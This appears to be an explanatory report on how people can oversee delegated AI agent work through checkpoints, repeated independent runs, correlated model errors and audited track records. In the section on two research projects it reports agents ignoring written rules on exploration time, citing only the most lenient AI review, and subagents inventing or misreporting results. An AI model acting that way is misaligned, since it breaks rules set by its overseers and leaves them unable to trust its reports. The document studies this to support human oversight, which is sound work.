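Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks. But the flowchart may also have done badly because it listed the agent's steps without showing whether the agent carried them out properly. Six participants explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

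AI researchers have long drawn a similar contrast between two ways of training a model. Outcome supervision rewards the model for its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that feedback on steps produced a better grader of mathematical solutions than feedback on answers alone. Their human labellers could tell whether a line of algebra was right. But an officer checking the step "compare similar towns" has to see which towns the agent picked, because the step is sound even if the choice of towns is not.

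In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and compared this display with the old one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
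| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display made people faster, especially when they caught an error (230 seconds instead of 271), but they missed just as many errors. With the old display, people felt less sure when they were accepting a wrong answer, so a manager could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer seemed unsure. With the new one, they felt about equally sure whether or not they were accepting a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed, because some were wrong.

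With so few people, all these effects are uncertain, and the participants were checking finished tasks instead of deciding whether work should continue. Still, the results are a reason not to give the officer a checklist that the agent has already ticked. The list of assumptions is more promising, since participants praised it and two used it to find errors in the second study. But it doesn't help much with gaps in a search. In the third study, every participant thought at least once that the agent hadn't been thorough enough, and one pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

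### Planning the work together

Magentic-UI builds some checkpoints into the software. It proposes a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent starts. If the plan stops working, the agent proposes a new one. A separate safeguard sorts actions by whether the agent can undo them. The agent can scroll without approval but always needs approval to upload a file. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

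*Magentic-UI* (2025), the paper that describes the system, tested how much a user's help improved the agent's success rate on 162 questions that required web searches, calculations or reading files. A second language model played the user, with a human-written guide to solving each question. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% without help to 51.9% with it, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

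The large gain may not come from the very few interruptions alone, because the simulated user also gave feedback on the plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent gave none. It also had a guide to solving every question, whereas the transport officer has no guide to whether free buses improve attendance.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives people more control by placing the plan in a shared document, where a researcher can edit each step, assign it to themselves or the agent, correct the output and rerun the later steps. Sixteen researchers used it for open questions from their own projects and compared it with a chatbot that used the same agent.

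Participants found the new system easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chatbot. They spent 34% of the session passively reading output, versus 54% with the chatbot. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. Nobody graded the finished research, so the study shows that people had more control but doesn't show that they produced better work.

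Many participants ran the plan one step at a time. Some checked the list of papers before the agent summarised them, because a bad list would have wasted every later step. Others preferred to let the agent continue while they read, since they could go back and change a step. This is sensible when the work is easy to rerun and the agent hasn't sent anything outside the organisation. The officer could let the agent start its outline while she reads the sources, but she shouldn't let it email the head teachers.

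Earlier research also suggests that human involvement can improve results. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Schmidgall and colleagues in which systems designed to automate research did significantly better work with human input at every stage. They also cite an experiment in which involving people while an agent carried out its plan improved the agent's performance but took a lot of mental effort.

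### Two research papers that a checkpoint might have saved

The most detailed evidence on where open-ended work goes wrong comes from two research projects that agents ran almost alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect whether a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

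For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, quickly gave up on them, and settled for less interesting ones.

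The logs show several moments when a person could have objected:

| Moment | What the agent did | What an expert could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing personality traits | Picked five, including "cheerful" and "verbose" | Why these five, when psychology has established sets? |
| Hour 5 of the personality project | Ended 42 planned hours of exploration after one method gave some positive results | What about the other two methods in your plan? |
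| First 14 hours of the detection project | Rejected all six of its approaches | Were the tests large and realistic enough to reject them? |
| After each AI review recommended rejection | Added caveats and continued | Should you start again? |

The second and third moments look the most useful. In the detection project, the agent had rejected its last approach with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been asked for could beat simpler methods. The expert reviewer called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failures to a general impossibility. He could have made the same objection on the first day from a half-page progress note.

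The researchers had set up a checkpoint. After seeing agents rush in trial runs, they barred the agent from writing its paper during the first 48 hours. But they let a subagent, a second AI that the first could call on, waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still settled too early. At this point the project needed someone who knew what a good paper in the field looks like, and the subagent could not fill that role.

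An expert's objection might not have been enough either. When AI reviews raised many of the same faults, including the hand-picked traits, the agents narrowed their claims, and they might have responded to a human the same way. At the third or fourth moment, the expert would probably have had to give an instruction, such as "discard this approach and test two new ones on real data", and then check that the agent had followed it, because the agents had already ignored written rules about exploration time and page limits. Nobody has tested how a corrected project would have turned out.

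There are other reasons for caution. The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. The reviewers had also spent months on these questions, so a typical delegator, who knows less, would miss more than they did.

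Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The agent found a realistic dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. While the first agents had left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, this one spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one. A checkpoint at half the budget would have taken a supervisor a few minutes and could have prevented this.

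People already intervene often in shorter research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the hardest tasks to check may be missing. The figure also doesn't distinguish planned reviews from quick corrections, or show how many tasks would have failed without help. Still, it suggests that delegators should set aside some time for steering, even with agents that usually succeed.

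### When checkpoints fail

People who get too many approval requests can start approving them without reading, which is often called approval fatigue. Six of the twelve people in the *Magentic-UI* user study thought the agent didn't need permission to put an item in a shopping basket, though participants wanted it to ask before paying. Some also found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan when they had requested the revision themselves. The sessions lasted an hour, which is too short to show how carefully people would read a request after dozens of others. The officer can test whether she is still reading plans carefully by having a colleague occasionally insert an error into one.

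Even an attentive reviewer may anchor on the first plan, judging whether it is acceptable without considering what else the agent could do. In the lab study by Feng and colleagues, people edited only about a third of the steps. The rest may have been good, or people may have found it easier to accept them than to think of better ones. As with the memo on Poland, the officer can write down her own approach first, or ask for two plans that differ in method.

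Checkpoints can also cost more than they save. The saving from a single checkpoint is roughly:

expected saving = chance of an error × share caught × hours the error would cost later

If there is a 10% chance of an error, a 70% chance of catching it and the error would take three hours to fix later, a checkpoint saves 13 minutes on average. The officer loses time if she needs 20 minutes to remember the project and read the material. If the error would instead lead to a badly designed bus scheme and 100 hours of extra work, the same 20 minutes save seven hours on average. Waiting for replies also causes delays. If an agent stops six times and gets each reply the next morning, a day's work takes more than a week. Two of the Magentic-UI participants preferred to get several questions at once.

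One way to reduce interruptions is to let the agent stop only when it is unsure. This works when the agent can detect that it is stuck, such as when a website won't load. It wouldn't have helped much with the personality project, where the agent abandoned its other methods because the first one seemed to work.

An agent can also leave out reasons to doubt its work. In both research projects, the most lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts while the others were far more critical, and the agents cited the lenient verdict in their final reports. Their subagents misreported or invented results five times, though the main agent caught each case. The officer should ask for the harshest criticism the agent has received, what it tried that failed, and what it has changed since the last checkpoint. She should then open at least one source or result herself, because a summary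 can be wrong in the same way as the pizza order.

### Fewer checkpoints, with more time for each

These drawbacks are a reason to use a few careful checkpoints rather than many hurried ones, especially when most of the risk lies in one stage. In the table, the plan has a 25% chance of a serious error and the other three stages have a 5% chance each.

| Checkpoints | Errors caught at each | Reports with an error left |
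|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 36% |
| One, after the plan | 70% | 21% |
| Four, done in a hurry | 40% | 22% |
| Four, done carefully | 70% | 12% |

One careful checkpoint does about as well as four hurried ones. Four careful ones do better, so the officer should keep them all if she has time to read everything. The comparison would also change if the plan were no riskier than the other stages, but both research projects suggest that early choices deserve extra attention.

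If she has only an hour before the final draft, she could spend thirty minutes on the question and the plan together, ten reading the questionnaire before it goes out, and twenty comparing the outline with the council's reason for asking. The agent can send her the list of towns without waiting for approval. If she later finds an unsuitable town, it can drop that town and rerun the comparison.

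## What disagreement between independent runs shows

Checkpoints take up a person's time, but an agent can often repeat a whole task for a few dollars. Suppose a charity pays for after-school tutoring in 40 schools. It gives the pupils' records to ten fresh copies of an agent and asks each one, "Did the tutoring work, and should we keep paying for it?" Seven recommend continuing and three recommend stopping.

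The charity can't do both, so either some of the runs are wrong or the request left something open that they settled differently. The charity would have learned less from a unanimous result. All ten runs might recommend continuing because the tutoring works, or because they all made the same mistake of comparing pupils who finished the course with everyone else, when pupils who finish are usually keener to begin with.

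Disagreement therefore proves that something needs attention, while agreement is only evidence, and weak evidence if the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

### Running a task several times

1. Start each run with a fresh context and no access to earlier answers. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data, and in trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied each other's work.
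2. Repeat the identical request a few times, then change one thing at a time: the wording, the model or the sources.
3. Reduce each report to its decision and its main reasons.
4. Group the reports by meaning, ignoring differences in wording.
5. Send the points of difference to a person who can settle them.

The identical runs show how much answers vary by chance, and the changed runs show what the answer depends on. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement had come from the order of the options. The charity should therefore put "stop" before "continue" in half of its requests.

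By the last step, the charity's research manager has half a page to read instead of ten reports. She might learn from it that the seven runs in favour compared average exam marks, while the three against compared the share of pupils who passed.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Ten reports never use exactly the same words, so a word-for-word comparison would make every run look different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then:

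semantic entropy = −sum of (*p* × log *p*)

"Keep the programme" and "renew the funding for another year" count as one answer. If all ten runs give answers with the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If seven recommend continuing and three recommend stopping, it is 0.61, and if all ten answers differ in meaning, it is 2.30. Without grouping answers by meaning, ten paraphrases of one recommendation would also score 2.30.

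Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that tend to change from run to run, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites a 2025 study that drew 15 answers to each question and measured how well semantic entropy told wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.88 when the wrong answers varied, but 0.46 when the model gave the same wrong answer every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models often assert confidently.

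The charity also shouldn't pick the model whose answers vary least. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. Within a single model, though, consistency didn't predict which concepts it would get wrong.

Long reports are harder to group. Two reports may both recommend continuing, one because marks rose and the other because parents like the tutors. If only one gives the number of pupils who dropped out, the other neither supports nor contradicts that number. *AGSC* (2026), a method for long texts, has to distinguish such irrelevant sentences from uncertain ones.

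*SeSE* (2025) describes how Farquhar and colleagues adapted their method to long texts. A model splits the text into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and answers those questions afresh. The entropy of the answers shows how stable each claim is. Checking a report with 60 claims, using three questions per claim and five answers per question, would require 900 answers and still would not test what the report left out. Comparing decisions and main reasons is cruder but takes much less work.

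### How much agreement is worth

If *n* runs have errors with an average correlation of *r*, then:

effective number of independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*r* is 0 if the runs err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. It measures only shared mistakes, whereas a correlation between human readers' scores can be a sign of reliability. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With independent errors, averaging *n* runs divides the variance by *n*. Correlation multiplies that reduced variance by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, so the average is only as precise as one from fewer independent runs. Ten runs with *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent runs (10 ÷ 6.4).

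| Correlation between errors | 3 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between runs is *r*, any number of runs is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ *r* independent ones. For repeated runs of one model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, which would make ten runs equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.7 independent runs. More runs then mostly confirm which answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

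The charity can't calculate *r* from its own ten recommendations because it doesn't know which ones are wrong. It would need similar questions with known answers, such as earlier programmes that someone later evaluated with a proper trial. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number also doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. The majority's accuracy depends on how accurate each run is and on which errors the runs share.

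### How often different models share errors

Using models from different companies reduces *r* less than people expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

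Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a judgment closer to the charity's. They measured how far each model's ratings differed from a person's, then correlated those differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. That probably overstates the models' shared errors, because wherever the person's rating was unusual, every model would seem to have made the same mistake.

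Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance, and compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. This test also used only multiple-choice questions.

Hossain and colleagues tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two responses. The table shows their results on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The five open-weight models, which anyone can download, were small.

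| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from rival companies, but together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Some of their shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make all three appear wrong at once. A mixed panel that included weaker models gave more independent opinions, but the majority vote of the leading three was more accurate. The mixed panel did better on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, scoring 71.3% compared with their 68.0%. So the charity should add a different model only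 if that model is reasonably good at this kind of task.

Even a unanimous panel of models can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But the panel did no better than its best member on one dataset and worse on two others.

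It is less clear how similar models are on open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the similarity of answers using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

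Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. For the charity, this means a high similarity score between two reports doesn't show that they make the same recommendation. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so it is worth asking some runs for a different approach.

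### Many analysts, one dataset

People also reach different conclusions from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In a later study, 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. Such studies are laborious. One in finance, with 164 teams, took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

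Gao and Xiao based their experiment on the finance study. Their 150 agents tested six hypotheses about ten years of trading in one fund, which cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. One hypothesis was about how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both measures are reasonable, and they gave different results because the fund's shares had become more expensive.

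That one choice explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned at most 0.25. An average of all 150 estimates would have described neither dollar volume nor share volume. The charity can likewise sort its reports by each choice made in the analysis, such as whether to use marks or pass rates, and see which choice separates "continue" from "stop".

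Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the disagreement between the agents. Written reviews by other AI systems left the spread almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank sharply among those using the same measure, but mostly because they copied. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. So if the charity shows its runs each other's reports, it shouldn't treat the resulting agreement as an answer.

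Agents can also all overlook the same option. In the human study, 58% of teams calculated relative changes from one period to the next, but all 150 agents fitted a trend line instead. The instructions may have encouraged this. The choice of method can also depend on the model. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one type of statistic, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. Ten runs of either model alone would have made the choice of statistic look more settled than it was.

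The wording of a request can bias the results. Bertran and colleagues had four models run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as unsound. The researchers told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

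Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect from stated beliefs alone. They gave agents a one-paragraph opinion for or against immigration and asked how immigration affects support for the welfare state. The two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions, and the gap between them was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when the team scrambled the data so that there was no effect to find. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one, so its assigned opinion could influence which one it chose.

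Reading a single report carefully would rarely have revealed the problem. At least two of three expert reviewers found no major error in 31 of 40 of these analyses, though the experts often disagreed with each other. A charity that writes "we hope to keep this programme" in its request may get a sound-looking analysis that favours keeping the programme. As with the memo on Poland, the charity can test for this by stating the opposite hope in its request for a few runs.

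Instead of repeating the whole task, the charity could ask one agent to list every choice an analyst might reasonably make, a second to remove the unsound ones, and a third to calculate the result for each remaining combination. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The main result kept its direction and remained statistically significant in 0% to 78% of the alternative analyses, depending on the paper. These percentages show how much a result can depend on choices that a report never mentions. They can't be used to estimate how often published research is wrong, because the ten papers weren't a random sample and AI agents decided which alternatives were sound.

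### Three causes of disagreement

Runs can disagree for much the same reasons as the museum's readers: chance, an ambiguous request, or a question on which reasonable people differ. There is a different test for each of these causes.

| Cause | Test | What the charity should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the identical request. Runs that made the same choices still give different answers | Average the estimates, or treat the decision as close |
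| Ambiguous request | Ask fresh runs what they think the question means before they answer. Their readings differ | Choose a reading and run the task again |
| Reasonable disagreement | Have each side redo its analysis with the other side's assumption. Its answer changes, and an expert finds both assumptions defensible | Have the trustees choose the assumption |

The ambiguity test should come first, because copies of one model may interpret an ambiguous request differently by chance, and their disagreement then looks like random variation. In the tutoring case, some runs took "work" to mean higher marks and others took it to mean more passes. Both groups can be right if the strongest pupils gained most and would have passed anyway. Once the charity says it cares about passes, the disagreement should mostly disappear, and if it persists, something else is causing it.

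Comparing how independent runs interpret a question is a more reliable way to detect ambiguity than comparing their answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers can vary even when the question is clear, because the model lacks knowledge. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) tried several ways to predict ambiguity, including counting a model's different answers, and none worked well.

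It also helps to ask more than one model. In *CLAIM* (2026), 88% of the requests in one test set needed clarification. Repeated runs of one model flagged 34% of the requests, and a group of different models flagged 73%. In another set, where 50% needed clarification, the figures were 31% and 61%, so the group must have raised some false alarms. The charity can resolve a false alarm in a minute by confirming what it meant.

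After the charity has clarified the request, its runs might still disagree about whether two more passes per hundred pupils justify $300 a pupil. The charity can ask a run that recommends stopping to recalculate with a higher value for each pass. It should give the run the other side's assumption without the conclusion, so that the run can't copy it. If the run then recommends continuing, the runs agree about the facts, and the trustees can't learn how much a pass is worth from further analysis.

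### When the minority is right

Averaging works best for numbers that vary by chance. If ten runs estimate how much the tutoring raised marks and their errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error to about 32% of a single run's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error only falls to 80% of a single run's.

A majority vote can discard the most valuable report, so a claim that can be checked should be checked, however many runs disagree with it. Suppose nine runs credit the tutoring with a rise in passes, and the tenth reports that the exam board made the paper easier that year. A vote would reject the tenth report, but the charity can find out whether it is right by phoning the exam board, which takes ten minutes. If the paper was easier, the charity can use other pupils' results to work out how much of the rise came from that.

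*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the loss. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this overstates the lost knowledge, because with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include the right answer about 99% of the time. The comparison with the best model is better evidence of the loss, though the charity would need an answer key to know which model is best.

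A lone dissenter is often wrong, so the charity can't just trust whichever run disagrees either. It should list every reason that appears in any report, however few runs gave it, and check those that would change the decision. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly argues for examining the reasoning behind answers instead of counting them. If the charity can't check any of the reasons, it can still use the vote as a rough guide, but should give it less weight because the runs may share errors.

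### When extra runs repay their cost

Suppose a single run gives the charity the wrong recommendation 20% of the time. Four extra runs expose half of those errors by disagreeing, and they also disagree with 40% of right recommendations. The research manager then settles each disagreement. She corrects 70% of the errors she sees, but also overturns 10% of the right recommendations that someone disputed. So:

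errors corrected = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7%

errors introduced = 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 3.2%

The share of wrong decisions falls from 20% to 16.2%. If a wrong decision costs $100,000, this reduction saves an average of $3,800 per decision. The four runs cost about $8, assuming $2 each, a little more than the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid per analysis. Disagreements arise in 42% of cases, and if the manager spends three hours on each at $50 an hour, her time costs an average of $63 per decision. The extra runs are worthwhile here, but they lose money if a wrong decision costs less than about $1,900.

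The result depends heavily on who settles the disagreements. If the manager overturned more than 22% of the right recommendations that came to her, the extra runs would make the charity's decisions worse. She should change the first recommendation only if she can name the fact or assumption that changed her mind, as she should after a debate between agents.

The number of runs matters less than how they differ. If one run in five would use pass rates, five runs have a 67% chance of including at least one that does, and ten have an 89% chance. But if the model never uses pass rates, even a hundred runs won't reveal that option. On Kohli's panel, the first five judges provided 90% of the independent information that all nine did. After about five runs of one model, the charity should spend its next dollars on a different model or a different set of records.

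## Track records in place of checking each task

Someone who delegates the same kind of job to an agent many times can use how often its past results were right to decide how far to trust the next one. They don't have to determine whether each result is right.

A housing association might use an agent to decide which roofs to replace. The agent reads photographs, repair records and old survey reports for 1,000 houses a year, and answers "replace now" or "can wait five years" for each. A surveyor can check an answer by inspecting the roof, which takes half a day and costs $400. Checking every roof would cost $400,000 a year and leave little reason to use the agent.

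Before the association can replace those surveys with a track record, it needs a defined class of tasks, scored outcomes for a fair sample of them, and a reason to think the next roof belongs to the class. Defining the class is hard because every roof belongs to many classes, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. The agent may have been right about 95% of tiled roofs but only 75% of roofs near the sea, and the next roof may be both tiled and near the sea. The best class would then be tiled roofs near the sea, but the association may have only three on record.

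A workable compromise is to use a few features that could plausibly affect the agent's errors, such as the roof's material and the age of the photographs. The association should choose these features before it sees the results, because otherwise someone could pick a class in which the agent looks good.

### Building the record

1. Log each answer as soon as the agent gives it, with the date, the model version and the type of roof.
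2. Then pick some of the answers at random and send a surveyor, who doesn't see what the agent recommended.
3. Score late outcomes when they arrive. If a roof that "can wait" leaks in its third winter, mark the entry as wrong.
4. Report the success rate with an interval, and say how many answers nobody has scored yet.

The log is necessary because people remember failures badly. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds the researchers had identified from online posts. Participants then read descriptions of some of these failures, and at least one person reported having experienced each kind. Thirteen of 16 people said they had used an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, but nobody had mentioned this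 unprompted.

Participants also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. These ratings weren't measurements, but they suggest that a record of the failures people notice would leave out some of the worst ones. Random surveys don't depend on anyone noticing a problem first.

Late outcomes can't replace the surveys. If the association replaces a roof on the agent's advice, nobody will learn whether the old one would have lasted. When the agent says a roof can wait, it takes five years to confirm that the agent was right, so the only such answers settled after one year are the wrong ones.

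### What 18 good results in 20 can show

If the surveyor checks 20 random answers and finds 18 right, the success rate is 90%, but the agent's true rate could be quite different. To find a 95% interval, the association looks for the lowest true rate at which 18 or more good results would still happen 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is *p*:

chance of 18 or more = 190 × *p*¹⁸ × (1 − *p*)² + 20 × *p*¹⁹ × (1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰

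The chance of 18 or more good results out of 20 is 2.5% when the agent's true success rate, *p*, is 68%, and the chance of 18 or fewer is 2.5% when *p* is 99%. The agent may therefore be wrong about anywhere from one in a hundred roofs to almost a third of them.

To see whether that range matters, assume a wrong answer costs $4,000 on average, through water damage or a roof replaced too early. If surveys are always right, skipping them saves money when the agent's error rate is below 10% ($400 ÷ $4,000).

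| Good results | Interval for the error rate | Cost of errors per unchecked roof |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1% to 32% | $50 to $1,270 |
| 90 of 100 | 5% to 18% | $200 to $700 |
| 190 of 200 | 2% to 9% | $100 to $360 |

Only the last record clearly justifies skipping a $400 survey. The first is compatible with both a large saving and a large loss.

### How many results to audit

Random audits measure an error rate, but they are a poor way to catch individual errors. If the association checks a share *a* of the answers at random and *b* of all the answers are bad, then:

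chance that every bad answer escapes = (1 − *a*)^*b*

| Share audited | 3 bad answers all escape | 20 bad answers all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 12% |
| 20% | 51% | 1% |

If the agent makes 20 mistakes, the association will probably learn from a 10% audit that something is wrong, but on average it will find only two of them. It then has to look for the others, perhaps by surveying similar roofs. The table also assumes that surveyors never miss a mistake. If they miss 30% of them, the chance that a 10% audit finds none of the 20 rises from 12% to 23%.

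### Letting a cheap signal decide when to inspect

The association can find more errors with the same number of surveys if it knows where they are more likely. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 houses have had a roof repair in the past two years. The association surveys all 200, plus a random 10% of the other 800, and finds 60 errors in the first group and 4 in the second.

That is 64 errors in 280 surveys, or 23%, but this overstates the agent's error rate because the association surveyed more of the suspicious houses. Each of the 80 randomly chosen houses represents ten, so the estimated total is 60 + 40 = 100 errors, or 10%. Surveying 280 houses at random would have found about 28 errors instead of 64.

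*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to paying for AI work. In its model, a buyer pays a provider for text, and the provider privately chooses which language model writes it. Better models cost more to run, so a provider on a fixed fee can make more money by using a cheap one. The buyer therefore announces a contract in advance that states which results of a cheap check will lead to a full inspection and how much the provider will earn in each case. The best contract makes the good model the provider's most profitable choice while spending as little as possible on payments and inspections.

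Inspection can cost as much as the buyer would gain from the work. In one of the paper's examples, good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the provider $1, but the buyer can tell it from worthless work only by paying $1 for an inspection. The buyer then spends $2 to get work worth $2.

The researchers prove that a computer can find the best contract efficiently if there are only a few models to choose from, or if the buyer wants the most expensive model and the cheap check's results are independent of the inspection's. In general, even finding a roughly optimal contract is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most experts doubt one exists.

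They then calculated contracts from two sets of benchmark data. The first set had three older OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts. The cheap check tested whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and in the inspection a human compared the answer with another model's. If a winning answer is assumed to be worth $2, the buyer's best contract is to inspect short answers and pay $0.47 for each one that wins, and to pay $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. The provider would then choose GPT-4o, the best of the three models, and the buyer would gain $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the closest contract that didn't adapt.

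The second set was about fixing software bugs, with two initial tests and eight optional ones. When further testing was cheap, the best policy was to inspect work that had passed both initial tests. When it cost more, it was better to inspect work that had failed both, and when it cost more still, to inspect nothing. So the work that looks worst isn't always the best work for buyers to inspect.

No real provider responded to these contracts, and the gain depends on the assumed prices. A contract like this also can't prevent mistakes that the best model would make anyway, so the housing association would still need random surveys to count them.

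Economists have studied such selective checks since the 1970s, under the name costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor who can learn a firm's earnings only through an expensive audit. With a fixed rule for when to audit, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The firm pays an agreed sum, and the investor audits it only if it reports that it can't pay. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, because the insurer doesn't have to verify small losses.

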